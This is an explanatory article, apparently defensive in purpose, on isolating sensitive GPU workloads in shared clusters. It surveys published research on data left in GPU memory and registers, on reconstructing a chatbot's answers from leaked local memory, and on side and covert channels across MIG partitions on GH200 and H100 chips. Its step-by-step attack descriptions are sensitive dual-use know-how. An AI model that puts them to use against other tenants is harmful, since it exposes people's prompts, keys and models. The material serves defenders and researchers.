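# Keeping sensitive GPU workloads off shared nodes, and checking that nodes are cleared between jobs

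## How GPU clusters are shared and what a job leaves behind

A GPU cluster is a group of servers whose graphics processing units (GPUs) do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Each server is a node, and a node usually holds several GPUs along with ordinary processors, memory, disks and network cards. The hardware is expensive and many jobs leave part of it idle, so operators share it among customers, among teams inside one company, or among projects of very different sensitivity. A tenant is a customer, team or project whose jobs must stay apart from everyone else's. Some clusters have a single tenant with many users, as in the chip maker NVIDIA's reference design for a cluster of B300 servers. A public cloud has many tenants, and its operator has to assume that some of them are hostile.

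Data can leak between tenants by two routes. In co-location, two jobs run at the same time on the same GPU or node, and one learns something about the other. In a handover, one job ends and the next receives its hardware, possibly with some of the first job's data still inside. Residual state is any data or altered settings that a finished job leaves in hardware, and clearing means erasing or resetting it before reuse. The two routes need separate defences because keeping other tenants off a node doesn't remove what an earlier job left in memory, and wiping memory between jobs doesn't protect a job from others running alongside it.

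### One inference job from submission to exit

Suppose a tenant wants to run inference, which means loading a trained language model and using it to answer prompts. The tenant submits the job to a scheduler, the software that decides which node runs each job. Slurm is a common scheduler in research computing, and Kubernetes is common in clouds. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* describes a cluster as a control plane, which runs the management software, and worker nodes, which run the tenants' jobs in units called pods.

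The chosen node starts a container or a virtual machine for the job. It downloads the software and often the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced). These downloads are commonly saved to local disk, which has plenty of room. The DGX B300, a current server with eight GPUs, has eight 3.84 TB cache drives and two 1.92 TB boot drives, according to NVIDIA. At this stage the node also receives any passwords and access keys that the job needs.

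Next, a program on the CPU reads the weights into host memory, the server's ordinary RAM, and moves them to the GPU. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues) describes the usual sequence in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system. The program allocates GPU memory, copies its data in, launches one or more kernels (functions that run on the GPU), copies the results back and frees the memory. All of this happens inside a GPU context, the counterpart of a process on a CPU. Each context has a distinct address space, according to NVIDIA's *Concepts*, so an ordinary read by one program should not reach another program's live data. That rule covers memory a context currently owns, but doesn't determine whether a new context can read data left in memory that an earlier one freed.

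The weights take up a large, fixed share of GPU memory. NVIDIA says that the 288 GB on a Blackwell Ultra chip, the GPU in this server, can hold a model of more than 300 billion parameters. In the company's four-bit format, which adds an eight-bit scale to every block of 16 values, 300 billion parameters take up roughly 170 GB. Much of the remaining memory holds the key-value cache. For every token (a word or part of a word) in a conversation, the model's attention layers compute two vectors, a key and a value, which the server stores to avoid recomputing them for each later token. The cache grows with the length and number of conversations in progress. It is sensitive because its contents derive directly from the users' prompts and the model's answers.

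This cache can quickly outgrow the GPU's memory (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, *PAGE404*, 2026), and developers then have to cap the length of conversations or move data back and forth between GPU and host memory. On NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, part of this traffic is automatic. Hardware counters track how often the GPU reads a region of host memory, and the driver moves the heavily used pages into GPU memory once the count passes a threshold (256 accesses by default). An operator therefore can't tell from a program's source code alone where a given piece of its data has been.

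While a kernel runs, small pieces of all this pass through memory on the GPU chip. A GPU has many streaming multiprocessors, each with its own registers and scratchpad. The registers hold the values of the current calculation. NVIDIA calls the scratchpad shared memory, but it is called local memory in the OpenCL programming standard. All the multiprocessors share an L2 cache, which holds recently used data from the large off-chip memory.

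When the job ends, the container or virtual machine disappears, the driver destroys the GPU context and the memory becomes available to others. Releasing memory does not by itself erase it, and researchers have recovered leftover data from GPUs whose memory was released but not erased. The disk may still hold the weights, logs and perhaps a crash dump.

| Where the data lies | Approximate capacity on one eight-GPU server | What an inference job puts there |
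|---|---|---|
| Off-chip GPU memory | 2.3 TB (288 GB per GPU) | Weights, key-value cache, prompts and answers |
| L2 cache | 1 GB (126 MB per GPU) | Recently used pieces of the above |
| Local memory and L1 cache | 0.3 GB (40 MB per GPU) | Working data of the current kernel |
| Registers | 0.3 GB (40 MB per GPU) | Values in the current calculation |
| Host memory | 2 TB, expandable to 4 TB | Weights during loading, overflow from the cache, keys |
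| Local disk | 31 TB of cache drives, 4 TB of boot drives | Software, copies of weights, logs, dumps |

The on-chip figures are estimates. NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture* lists 65,536 32-bit registers (256 KB) per multiprocessor, plus 256 KB of combined L1 cache and local memory, of which a program can use up to 228 KB as local memory. The table multiplies these by the 160 multiprocessors of the full Blackwell Ultra design, so a chip with some of them disabled has less. The L2 figure is for the closely related GB200. Each Blackwell Ultra multiprocessor also has 256 KB of "tensor memory" for intermediate results of matrix multiplication, which adds another 40 MB per GPU. The total for off-chip memory is also uncertain, because NVIDIA advertises the same server with 2.1 TB.

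A GPU's on-chip memory is less than a thousandth the size of its off-chip memory. A job constantly overwrites on-chip memory, so any data left there comes from the job's last moments. Off-chip memory can hold a whole model and many users' conversations.

A training job leaves behind training data and model weights. Batches of the data pass through host and GPU memory, and the job periodically saves full copies of the weights, called checkpoints, often to disk.

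Normal jobs don't access some parts of the server's memory. The DGX B300 has a baseboard management controller (a small separate computer for remote administration) and ten network cards, two of which are BlueField-3 cards with their own processors, and all of these run firmware. An inference job doesn't need to access this firmware, but a tenant with full control of the machine may be able to.

### Containers, virtual machines and bare metal

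A container gives a job its own view of files, processes and network, but the job still runs on the host's operating-system kernel. The US standards institute NIST describes this as operating-system virtualization in its *Application Container Security Guide*. Containers on one node therefore share the kernel, and with it the GPU driver. Nazaraliyev and colleagues stress that they share both even when each container has its own hardware partition of the GPU.

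A virtual machine has its own kernel but shares the physical machine with other guests, along with the hypervisor, the program that divides the machine among them. The hypervisor can pass a whole GPU through to one guest or give the guest a fraction of one. On bare metal, a tenant gets the entire server with no hypervisor and shares nothing on the node during the tenancy, but inherits the disks and firmware from the previous tenant.

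AWS's *Tenant Isolation* suggests sandboxing for clusters whose tenants may run untrusted code. Sandboxing puts a pod's containers inside a very small virtual machine or on a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program.

The choice matters most when a barrier fails. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Multi-tenancy security*, an attacker who gains access to a host in a Kubernetes cluster can retrieve every secret and storage volume mounted on it, and may then move to other parts of the cluster. Kubernetes' isolation features reduce that risk but don't remove it.

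### Four ways to divide a GPU

A normal GPU request in Kubernetes gives exclusive access unless an administrator has turned on sharing. NVIDIA hardware supports four main sharing methods.

Time-slicing lets several jobs take turns on the whole GPU. The administrator configures a node to advertise each GPU as several replicas, which the scheduler assigns independently. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that there is no memory or fault isolation between replicas, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning. Taken literally, the lack of memory isolation seems to conflict with the separate address spaces of GPU contexts. It most likely means that the jobs share one pool of memory with no fixed amount for each, not that one job can simply read another's live data.

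The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run work on a GPU at the same time. Its clients have separate GPU address spaces but share caches and memory bandwidth, and NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* explains that a fatal fault in one client forces every client on that GPU to exit. An MPS server normally accepts processes from only one user. In multi-user mode, all clients appear as the root user, and NVIDIA advises enabling this mode only where isolation between users can safely be ignored.

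*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, a survey (Wang and Oswald, 2024), states that MPS is unsuitable for multi-tenant systems because it lacks the address-space isolation of true GPU virtualization. NVIDIA's current manual, which is the better guide to current hardware, contradicts the claim about address-space isolation. MPS is still unsuitable for multi-tenant systems because of its shared faults and weak separation of users.

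Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into up to seven hardware partitions, each with its own multiprocessors, L2 cache slices, memory controllers and memory. A Blackwell Ultra chip, for example, can be split into two instances of 140 GB or seven of 34 GB. NVIDIA's *Introduction* describes MIG as a way for cloud providers to keep one client from affecting another, but researchers have since shown that the partitions leak some information about each other.

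A virtual GPU (vGPU) appears to a virtual machine as a GPU of its own. It has a fixed amount of memory, which NVIDIA's *Overview* says stays reserved until the vGPU is destroyed. Virtual machines that share a physical GPU either take turns on the whole GPU or run in parallel on MIG partitions.

Administrators can combine these methods, for instance by time-slicing one MIG instance among several jobs. A record that a job ran on MIG therefore doesn't prove that the job had its instance to itself.

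### Which arrangement exposes which route

The table assumes that different tenants use the hardware and that nothing clears it between jobs.

| Arrangement | Co-location | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing between containers | Exposed: same GPU, driver and kernel | Exposed whenever a job exits |
| MPS | Exposed: same GPU at the same moment, with shared faults | Exposed whenever a client exits |
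| MIG between containers | Partly exposed: separate GPU memory and L2 cache, shared driver and kernel | Exposed when a new job receives the same memory |
| vGPU | Partly exposed: separate kernels and guest drivers, shared chip | Exposed when a new vGPU receives the same memory |
| Whole GPU on a shared node | Partly exposed: host processors, memory and disks still shared | Exposed for the GPU and for the job's traces on the host |
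| Whole node for one tenant | Closed on the node itself | Exposed when the node changes tenant |

Under every arrangement, data left on a node can still reach the next tenant. A dedicated node, which the scheduler reserves for one tenant or one sensitivity class, removes the neighbours and makes handovers between tenants rarer. But each handover can expose more, because the next tenant receives all eight GPUs, the host memory and the disks, and on bare metal may also be able to inspect the firmware.

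Time-slicing has features of both routes. The jobs are neighbours, but they take turns on the same multiprocessors, so registers and local memory pass repeatedly from one job to the other while both are still running. Clearing them only when a job ends is too late to cover these switches.

### What an attacker could gain, and with what access

The attacker in this setting is another tenant with an ordinary account and permission to run jobs. Defending against a dishonest operator or someone with physical access to the server requires other measures.

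An attacker who exploits the handover between jobs gets data in its original form, such as weights, prompts and answers, or training examples. A fragment's usefulness to the attacker depends on the type of data, since a few hundred megabytes of weights is not a working model but a single prompt may contain a medical record. The attacker needs to run a job on the same hardware after the victim's, before the leftover data is overwritten or cleared. An ordinary job's permissions may be enough to read what remains in GPU memory. Wang and Oswald attribute this to GPUs having long lacked the stricter memory isolation that CPUs have generally enforced. Reading raw disks or altering firmware requires administrator rights on the machine, which a bare-metal tenant has by design. The attacker usually can't choose whose data turns up, but on a busy cluster it may be enough to run many short jobs and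 check what earlier jobs left behind.

An attacker who shares a GPU or node with another job mostly learns facts about that job, usually through a side channel, which is a leak through a measurable effect of a computation, such as its timing. The attacker might learn which model the other job runs or how long its prompts are. Gu and colleagues argue that even token counts can hint at the topic of a task. The attacker's job must run on the same GPU or node at the same time as the victim's, and in the threat model of Nazaraliyev and colleagues it has no superuser rights. Sharing hardware with a particular victim is harder to arrange than sharing it with any other user, but they cite earlier work that achieved it in commercial clouds.

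The same physical effects can be used to send data deliberately. In a covert channel, malicious code inside the sensitive job signals to a program outside it, for example by creating delays that the program can measure. This matters for jobs without network access, where a compromised software library would otherwise have no way to send data out. The attacker needs code running both inside and outside the job, but can then choose what to leak.

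A co-located attacker can also try to take over the node by exploiting a flaw in the container software, the driver or the kernel. An attacker who succeeds can read the weights, prompts and access keys of every job on that host, and can also alter firmware or plant a program. Wiping the GPU's memory doesn't remove either of these, and if one survives the handover, the next tenant starts work on a machine that someone else already controls.

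## Data left in GPU memory after a job ends

When a program frees main memory, the operating system usually leaves the old contents in place, but guarantees that the next program to receive that memory will read only zeros until it writes its own data. GPUs long offered no such guarantee, because a GPU manages its memory outside the operating system's control, as Zhou, Diao and colleagues explain in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016). The driver marks a finished job's physical memory as free and later assigns it to another job. If the new job reads that memory before anything overwrites it, it gets the old job's data. The separate address spaces of GPU contexts don't prevent this, because by then the memory belongs to the new job.

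Clearing GPU memory takes time, and it takes longer when there is more memory to clear. Writing zeros uses memory bandwidth, which many GPU programs are already short of. Early GPUs mostly drew graphics, where speed mattered a great deal and leftover data seemed harmless.

### Early experiments on off-chip memory

*CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) found that NVIDIA GPUs leaked data from off-chip memory, local memory and registers. One experiment relied on register spilling, in which a kernel that needs more registers than it can have stores the excess values in off-chip (global) memory. One process allocated 32 MB of global memory. Another then reserved 32 KB of registers and copied out their contents, which leaked 64 KB of data over two rounds. *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2014) reported that widely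 used NVIDIA and AMD GPUs allocated memory pages without initializing them.

In *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*, Maurice, Neumann and colleagues (2014) tested whether the data also survived a change of user or virtual machine. They used a Fermi-generation NVIDIA Quadro card, a newer Tesla K20, and a rented Amazon instance with a Tesla GPU. One program wrote recognizable strings into global memory and freed it, and a second program allocated memory and searched for the strings. Between the two programs, the researchers switched users, rebooted the system, reset the GPU, replaced the virtual machine or cut the power.

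On the Quadro card, only a loss of power erased the strings. The Tesla results depended on whether error-correcting code (ECC) and persistence mode were on. ECC stores check bits alongside the data so that the hardware can repair flipped bits. Persistence mode keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU. After a switch of users, the strings were gone only if ECC was on and persistence mode was off. In the other three combinations, the second user could read them.

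Maurice and colleagues inferred that loading the driver with error correction (ECC) enabled wiped the GPU's memory. Loading the same driver with ECC disabled left the data in place, so they concluded that the wipe existed to support error correction and protected data only by accident. An administrator could therefore remove the protection without realizing it, either by turning ECC off to free the 12.5% of memory it used or by keeping the driver loaded so that programs started faster.

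The researchers also tested the handover between virtual machines directly. In the laboratory, they ran the writing program in one virtual machine, destroyed it, started another and recovered the data, under both Xen and KVM. Recovery failed with ECC on. The evidence from Amazon is weaker because the researchers couldn't arrange to get the same physical GPU back after giving up an instance, so they never tested a handover between customers. They found only that data survived a reboot or GPU reset within a single instance once ECC was off. Amazon's instances had ECC on and persistence off by default, and its security team told the researchers that it already dealt with the problem before allocating a new instance.

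In a final experiment, the researchers tested whether users could clear GPU memory themselves. They ran a program that allocated as much of the memory as it could and overwrote it. They then read the whole memory through a lower-level hardware path that requires administrator rights, and found a portion that the program had missed. The memory had become fragmented, and the program could overwrite only what the driver's allocator gave it.

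### From planted strings to real documents

Recovering a planted string is much easier than interpreting another user's leftover data. GPU memory has no labels to show where an image starts or how wide it is. Zhou and colleagues solved this problem for images. Neighbouring rows usually look alike, so the bytes repeat about once per row, and a Fourier transform (which finds repeating patterns in a signal) can estimate the width.

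The researchers' machines had two AMD cards, an HD 6350 and an R7 250X, and an NVIDIA GTX 750, each with 512 MB to 1 GB of memory. The attacking program ran under an ordinary user account. When free memory suddenly increased, meaning that another program had just released some, it copied the contents of the released memory. In a controlled test it recovered all 29 sample photographs, even after the researchers had shrunk them to the size of icons. It also found pictures that the test program had never loaded, presumably from other software on the machine.

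The researchers then tried four commercial or widely used programs:

| Program | GPU maker | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | AMD | Pieces of pages, tabs and the address bar. A Gmail session yielded 113 images, some showing the user's address, senders and the start of messages |
| Adobe Reader | AMD | Lines of text and parts of figures, including some from pages not on the screen |
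| GIMP (image editor) | AMD | Nearly whole pictures with some filters, nothing with others |
| Matlab | NVIDIA | Large fragments, which could be rearranged into part or all of the picture |

In a test on banking websites, Zhou and colleagues could read account balances and a card number. The attack also worked across virtual machines that used the R7 250X in turn, recovering 25 of the 29 sample pictures completely and two partially. They attribute the slightly worse result to the time it takes to start a new virtual machine, during which other activity can overwrite the data.

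The drivers tested are now about a decade old, and Wang and Oswald report that vendors have patched many flaws of this type. The experiments still matter for designing handovers between jobs because they show how little the attacker needed. A current data-centre GPU has hundreds of times more memory than these cards. If nothing cleared that memory, a small job could leave most of a larger earlier job's data in place.

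### LeftoverLocals and the reconstruction of a chatbot's answers

Local memory, the small scratchpad on the GPU chip, got much less attention until January 2024. That month, *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that on GPUs from several makers, one program could read data another had left in local memory. In the basic test, one program filled local memory with a known number and a second program looked for it.

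Sorensen and Khlaaf demonstrated the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card with 84 compute units, AMD's counterpart to streaming multiprocessors. Each unit has 64 KB of local memory, for a total of about 5.5 MB, and they could read that amount each time they launched a kernel. The victim was running a language model with 7 billion parameters in llama.cpp, a popular program for local inference. The model had 33 layers, so reading the local memory once per layer gives roughly the 181 MB per query that they report.

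This is a small fraction of the data the model processes. Single layers can have weights and inputs of hundreds of megabytes, and the attacker gets about 2.5 MB of each. That was still enough to reconstruct the model's answers, for two reasons.

During one query, the attacker collects about 80 MB of weights, enough to identify which published model the victim is running. The attacker can then download the complete weights.

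The other reason is the size of the inputs to the final calculation. To choose each token of the answer, the model multiplies a large matrix of weights by a short vector that summarizes everything computed so far. The matrix was 128 MB, far too large for local memory, but the attacker could download it as part of the published model. The vector was only 4 KB, and an efficient program keeps the whole vector in local memory because it uses it repeatedly, so the attacker could read all of it. Multiplying the two gives the same token that the victim saw.

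The reconstructed text had some repeated, missing or wrong tokens, but a reader could follow the conversation. Some errors were close to the original, such as "Facebook" in place of another company's name.

Two conditions limit the result. First, the researchers replaced llama.cpp's routine for the final multiplication with their own, which kept the vector in local memory. They consider their version more standard, but the original code would have required a more complicated attack. Second, the attacker must be able to obtain the model's weights. A company's unreleased model would still leak fragments of weights and intermediate values, but turning them into readable text would be considerably harder.

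In LeftoverLocals, the victim's job was still running when its data leaked. On most platforms a GPU finishes one kernel before it starts the next, and the attacker's kernel ran in the gaps between the victim's. The attack therefore needs co-location, even though it reads residual state. To prevent it, local memory has to be wiped between kernels, before an attacker's kernel can run. The open-source Mesa driver for AMD GPUs cleared local memory after each computation, but it used a separate kernel to do so, and an attacker's kernel could run first.

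Sorensen and Khlaaf tested devices from seven vendors. The table gives their results and the position in early 2024.

| Vendor | Result of the test | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak on two desktop cards and one integrated GPU | Confirmed, with fixes still under investigation |
| Apple | Leak on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips. The iPad appeared to be patched on a retest, but the MacBook did not |
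| Qualcomm | Leak on two phones | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Only zeros on the one device tested, but Google found the leak on others | Fix released in December 2023 |
| Arm | Values other than zero on three devices | Arm reviewed them and said they were not a leak |
| Intel | Only zeros on one small computer | No reply |
| NVIDIA | Only zeros on a GeForce RTX 4070 | Said its devices were not affected |

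AMD's later list of remedies in *GPU Memory Leaks* shows that the problem also affects data-centre accelerators for AI and scientific computing, including the Instinct MI210, MI250, MI300A and MI300X. AMD released the remedy for most of them between May 2024 and early 2025, but the MI210's fix for separating virtual machines is dated June 2025, about 17 months after the disclosure. The remedy is an optional mode that clears data between processes. It is off by default, so an up-to-date driver doesn't prove that an AMD node is protected.

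### Registers

On the day LeftoverLocals became public, another group posted *Whispering Pixels* (Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert, 2024), which reports a similar leak from registers. The group tested an M1 MacBook Air, an iPhone X, a Samsung phone with a Qualcomm GPU, and an NVIDIA RTX 2070. On all four, a kernel could read registers it had never written to and find values from an earlier kernel.

On the NVIDIA card, the leak exposed only values that the earlier kernel had last written to memory, and only half of those in each group of 32 threads. On the Apple and Qualcomm chips, it also exposed intermediate values of a calculation. The limits on the NVIDIA leak protect neural networks less than they might seem to, because the two frameworks the researchers examined, PyTorch and tinygrad, run each layer as a separate kernel, which has to write its output to memory for the next layer to use.

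Pustelnik and colleagues used the NVIDIA card to recover text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. At its first step, GPT-2 turns each token into a list of 768 numbers and adds another list that encodes the token's position. With 50,257 possible tokens and 1,024 positions, there are about 51 million possible sums, few enough to compute in advance. A leaked run of 16 numbers was enough to identify the sum, and therefore the token. They report no wrong or missing tokens, and reconstruction took 22.5 seconds per token on a desktop machine.

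This attack has different limitations from LeftoverLocals. The attacker needs only the model's table of token values, not all its weights, so a larger model offers no extra protection. But the attacker must still be able to get that table, and the experiment used a small model on a consumer card. Two cooperating programs could also use the leak as a fast covert channel, exchanging 240 megabits per second on the RTX 2070.

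Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm all reproduced the problem and said they were working on fixes. Pustelnik and colleagues found no indication of a defence against register leaks in NVIDIA's published material on the H100, its main data-centre GPU at the time. They didn't test an H100, so they didn't establish whether it was vulnerable.

AMD wasn't among the vendors in the experiment, but its products also had the flaw. In August 2024 it published *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, which covers the vulnerability CVE-2024-21969. The remedy for Instinct accelerators is the same optional mode as for LeftoverLocals, and it is listed for the same four models. AMD was still adding fixes for laptop and embedded processors in February 2026. According to Wang and Oswald, researchers found a related fault in Intel's integrated GPUs, which failed to clear registers and local memory when switching between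 programs.

### Uncleared global memory returns in 2025

In February 2025, AMD disclosed CVE-2024-36353 in *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*. Its Linux drivers hadn't sufficiently cleared global memory, so a process could read data another had left on the same GPU. This is the oldest version of the problem, and essentially what Lee and colleagues had reported eleven years earlier. Two groups, one of which included Sorensen, found the AMD flaw.

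The flaw had a limited effect on AI clusters. AMD lists the Instinct MI100 through MI300X as not affected, and it doesn't believe the flaw affects products using ROCm, its GPU computing software. The affected products were mainly desktop cards, laptop chips and embedded processors, although AMD also tells owners of three Radeon PRO cards in its data-centre range to contact the company. Linux kernel 6.10 and later versions include the fix, and AMD added it to its own driver package for Radeon cards in May 2025. A cluster built from cheaper Radeon cards could still be exposed if it runs an older driver.

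NVIDIA has had a comparable driver flaw more recently than the experiments of the 2010s. In a June 2024 entry, stack.watch's *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Windows* (2024) describes a vulnerability that could disclose information from "a previous client or another process" and attributes it to improper initialization. The flaw affects Windows, which few AI clusters use. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-24198* describes a 2026 flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver, which is closer to a cluster's normal setup, but this flaw is weaker evidence. An advanced attacker who already has high privileges could exploit a timing error to leak sensitive memory, but the description doesn't establish that the memory came from a finished job.

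### What is known about each kind of memory

| Memory | Makers whose GPUs leaked | Evidence from data-centre hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Off-chip (global) memory | NVIDIA and AMD | Demonstrated on a Tesla K20 in 2014. AMD says its Instinct accelerators are not affected by the 2025 flaw |
| Local memory | NVIDIA (2013), AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination, Intel (integrated) | AMD lists remedies for four Instinct models |
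| Registers | NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Intel (integrated) | AMD lists remedies for the same four models. The NVIDIA test used a consumer card |
| L2 cache and tensor memory | None of these experiments read leftover data from them | None |

Drivers have improved most clearly in how they handle off-chip memory, where a handover could expose the most data. Local memory and registers are mainly a danger when tenants take turns on a GPU that is still in use, because the attacker can then collect a little data at every switch. Data can also remain in the server's ordinary RAM. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports tests in which prompts remained readable there even though a GPU was doing part of the inference.

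There is limited evidence that NVIDIA GPUs, which most large AI clusters use, are free of LeftoverLocals. A note on the flaw by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, states that testers did not observe it on NVIDIA devices. That statement is based on one consumer card, which Sorensen and Khlaaf tested through two programming interfaces. They also found no leak when they tested Imagination hardware, but Google then found it on other Imagination GPUs.

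A test can also read zeros because of the software used to run it. When Sorensen and Khlaaf ran their search through WebGPU, the interface that lets web pages use a GPU, they saw only zeros even on devices they knew to be vulnerable, because WebGPU initializes local memory itself. An attacker would use another interface. Pustelnik and colleagues could not trigger the register leak with ordinary source code because the compilers never produced the necessary instructions, so they had to edit the compiled program. A tester who relied on the normal tools would have wrongly declared the RTX 2070 clean.

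NVIDIA's statement that LeftoverLocals did not affect its devices carries more weight, since the company can inspect its designs. But the statement covers only local memory, and NVIDIA had reproduced the register leak on its hardware by the time *Whispering Pixels* appeared. Operators also can't tell from the statement what clears the memory, which matters because clearing can depend on configuration. On the Tesla K20, memory was empty after a change of user if ECC was on and the driver had been unloaded, but data remained if ECC was off or the driver stayed loaded. A tester who tried only the first configuration would have missed the leak.

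"Cleared by design" would be a stronger claim than "not observed" because the vendor would commit to erasing a specific memory at a specific event, such as the end of a process or a GPU reset, and would state which settings can disable the erasure. An operator could then check a node against that commitment and treat any surviving data as a defect. With only "not observed", the operator has to guess whether the next driver update or a different card from the same vendor will behave the same way.

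## Leaks and takeovers between jobs running at the same time

Clearing a node removes data left by finished jobs, so it doesn't protect a job from others running at the same time. When two programs compete for the same cache, buffer or driver, each slows down while the other is busy. An attacker can learn about a neighbouring job by timing these delays in its own program, and can record them before the victim's job ends and the operator wipes the memory. An attacker who takes over the GPU or the host can read the victim's data directly while the job is running, because the job needs that data in memory.

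When jobs take turns on a GPU, the GPU could clear shared components at every switch. It can't clear a component that two jobs are using at the same moment, so either the chip maker has to divide that component between the jobs or the operator has to keep other tenants away from it.

### Page counters on the GH200

NVIDIA's GH200 combines an Arm processor and a Hopper GPU in one module. Its driver uses page-access counters to decide what to move from host memory to the GPU. In October 2026, Nazaraliyev and colleagues showed that these counters leak information between tenants, even when each tenant has its own MIG partition.

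They worked out that the GPU has only 256 counters, in eight sets of 32. Each counter covers 2 MB of physical memory. When a set is full and the GPU reads a new region, it reassigns an existing counter to that region and the old count is lost.

To test whether MIG divides the counters, the researchers had one process read a page almost often enough to trigger its move to the GPU. A second process then read many other pages, after which the first process made the remaining reads. Once the second process had read about 360 to 380 pages, the first process's page usually failed to move because its count had disappeared. This number of pages was the same whether the processes shared an undivided GPU or ran in separate MIG instances.

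The driver causes a second leak. It serves every tenant on the machine and handles page-move requests in a series of steps, so a request takes longer when another tenant is starting kernels or allocating memory. A tenant can measure this delay with an ordinary account.

A program can use either leak to send data deliberately. A sender in one MIG instance used the counters to transmit about 8,500 bits per second to a receiver in another, with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets of counters raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to roughly 5%. The channel based on driver delays reached 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate, but worked in only about half of the runs.

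At 8,500 bits per second, malicious code could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 0.03 seconds. It could send roughly 92 MB in a day, so sending a 170 GB model would take about five years. The channel is therefore a serious threat to keys and prompts, but a poor way to steal a large model.

The researchers also used the leaks to spy on programs that weren't cooperating. They recorded the delays or lost counts that known programs caused, trained a classifier on the recordings, and used it to identify what a victim was running.

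| What the attacker tried to learn | Source of the leak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 GPU benchmarks was running | Counters | 94% correct |
| Which of 25 NVIDIA sample programs was running | Driver delays | Nearly 94% correct |
| Which of 20 language models was running | Driver delays | Up to 94% correct |
| The same 20 models, on another provider's machine | Driver delays | 72% correct |
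| Which of 25 CPU benchmarks was running | Driver delays | Up to 89% correct |
| How many tokens a language model processed | Driver delays | Average error of 4.6 tokens |

The 94% figure is for versions of the ten benchmarks that the researchers changed to use host memory, the only memory the counters track. A program that keeps its data in GPU memory in the usual way wouldn't leak through the counters. The driver delays don't depend on the use of host memory, so they are the more general problem.

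The 72% result, compared with 5% for random guessing, is probably the best guide to a real attack on language models. For that test, the researchers trained the classifier on a machine at CloudLab, a research facility, and tried it on a machine with a different driver version, rented from the cloud company Lambda. An attacker who rents the same type of machine from the victim's provider might do better.

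The token estimate comes from a much easier setting than a commercial chatbot. It covers 20 prompts on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and counts prompt and answer tokens together. The model processed one prompt at a time, so the job's running time closely followed the number of tokens. A busy service usually processes many users' prompts together, which would make any one prompt harder to pick out.

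The CPU result is surprising because the victim didn't have to use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute it to a lock that the driver needs when it reads a process's memory map. That explanation seems incomplete, since the lock belongs to a single process and the attacker and victim run separate ones. General competition for the host's processors may also contribute. Whatever the cause, the measured accuracy shows that a tenant's CPU jobs can leak through a neighbour's GPU.

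The counters can also keep their values after a process exits. In one experiment, a program read a page 128 times and exited, then ran again and read it another 128 times. The page moved to the GPU, which normally requires 256 reads, as long as another process had kept the GPU in use between the two runs. If the GPU had been idle, the driver reset the counters when the program restarted. A busy shared GPU may never be idle, so its counts can carry over from one job to the next. The researchers propose that an attacker could use the leftover counts to estimate, to within about 5%, how often a victim read a region of memory.

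NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but said it doesn't consider them a security issue. It called the leak coarse and said that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, the fast connection between its chips. The researchers replied that their attacks don't require tenants to share a physical NVLink connection, and that tenants on machines with several GH200s could still delay one another through the driver.

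The spying attacks leak only coarse information. They reveal the name of a model or the length of a conversation, but none of its text. The covert channel, however, can carry any data the sender chooses.

A hardware fix would give each MIG instance its own counters. Separating the drivers would also help. NVIDIA's virtual GPUs give each tenant its own guest driver, but NVIDIA doesn't support them on Arm machines such as the GH200. Even where they are supported, the guest drivers all depend on one manager program on the host, and the delays might reappear there.

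### The partitioned cache on the H100

An operator could avoid the counter leak by choosing hardware other than the GH200. But Gu and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) found a leak between MIG instances on the more common H100. It involves the L2 cache, which MIG explicitly divides.

The researchers first confirmed that a program in one instance can't push another instance's data out of the cache. This rules out the classic cache attack, in which the attacker fills the cache and checks which of its own data the victim displaced. To look for subtler interference, they ran a program that did little except count upwards in one instance, while another instance ran various kinds of GPU activity. They used NVIDIA's performance profiler to record how many cache requests it attributed to the counting program.

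Ordinary reads and writes in the second instance had no visible effect, but the number rose sharply when that instance launched a kernel, created or destroyed a GPU context, or made certain memory-management calls. These all trigger memory barriers, which force memory operations to take effect in the right order. The second instance's barriers were reaching the first instance's cache slices.

Cloud providers usually deny tenants access to the profiler, but an attacker can still exploit the leak by timing its own memory reads. The researchers found that one type of read consistently runs slower when another instance issues barriers.

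Language models launch kernels constantly, in patterns that differ between models. Gu and colleagues used these patterns to identify which model was running. They could also tell when it finished reading the prompt and began generating the answer, and they estimated the number of tokens in each from how long each phase lasted. In a second attack, they worked out which of several candidate graphs (networks of linked data points) a program was analysing. Unlike the counter-based attack on the GH200, this one doesn't require the victim to keep its data in host memory.

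NVIDIA asked the researchers in July 2025 to keep the findings private for three months, and lifted the restriction that October. The result also matters for confidential computing, a mode that isolates a job in hardware, because NVIDIA presents the divided cache as a protection there too. The researchers couldn't test MIG with confidential computing because NVIDIA hadn't yet released a driver that supported both. They also told AMD about the findings, because its MI300X has a similar partitioning feature, but they had no AMD GPU to test.

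A tenant is unlikely to notice either attack on MIG. Researchers have proposed using the GPU's performance counters to detect side channels. But Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that MIG divides the counters between instances, so a monitor in the victim's instance would probably miss an attacker in another. The operator would need to monitor all the instances from the host.

### Address-translation buffers in virtual GPUs

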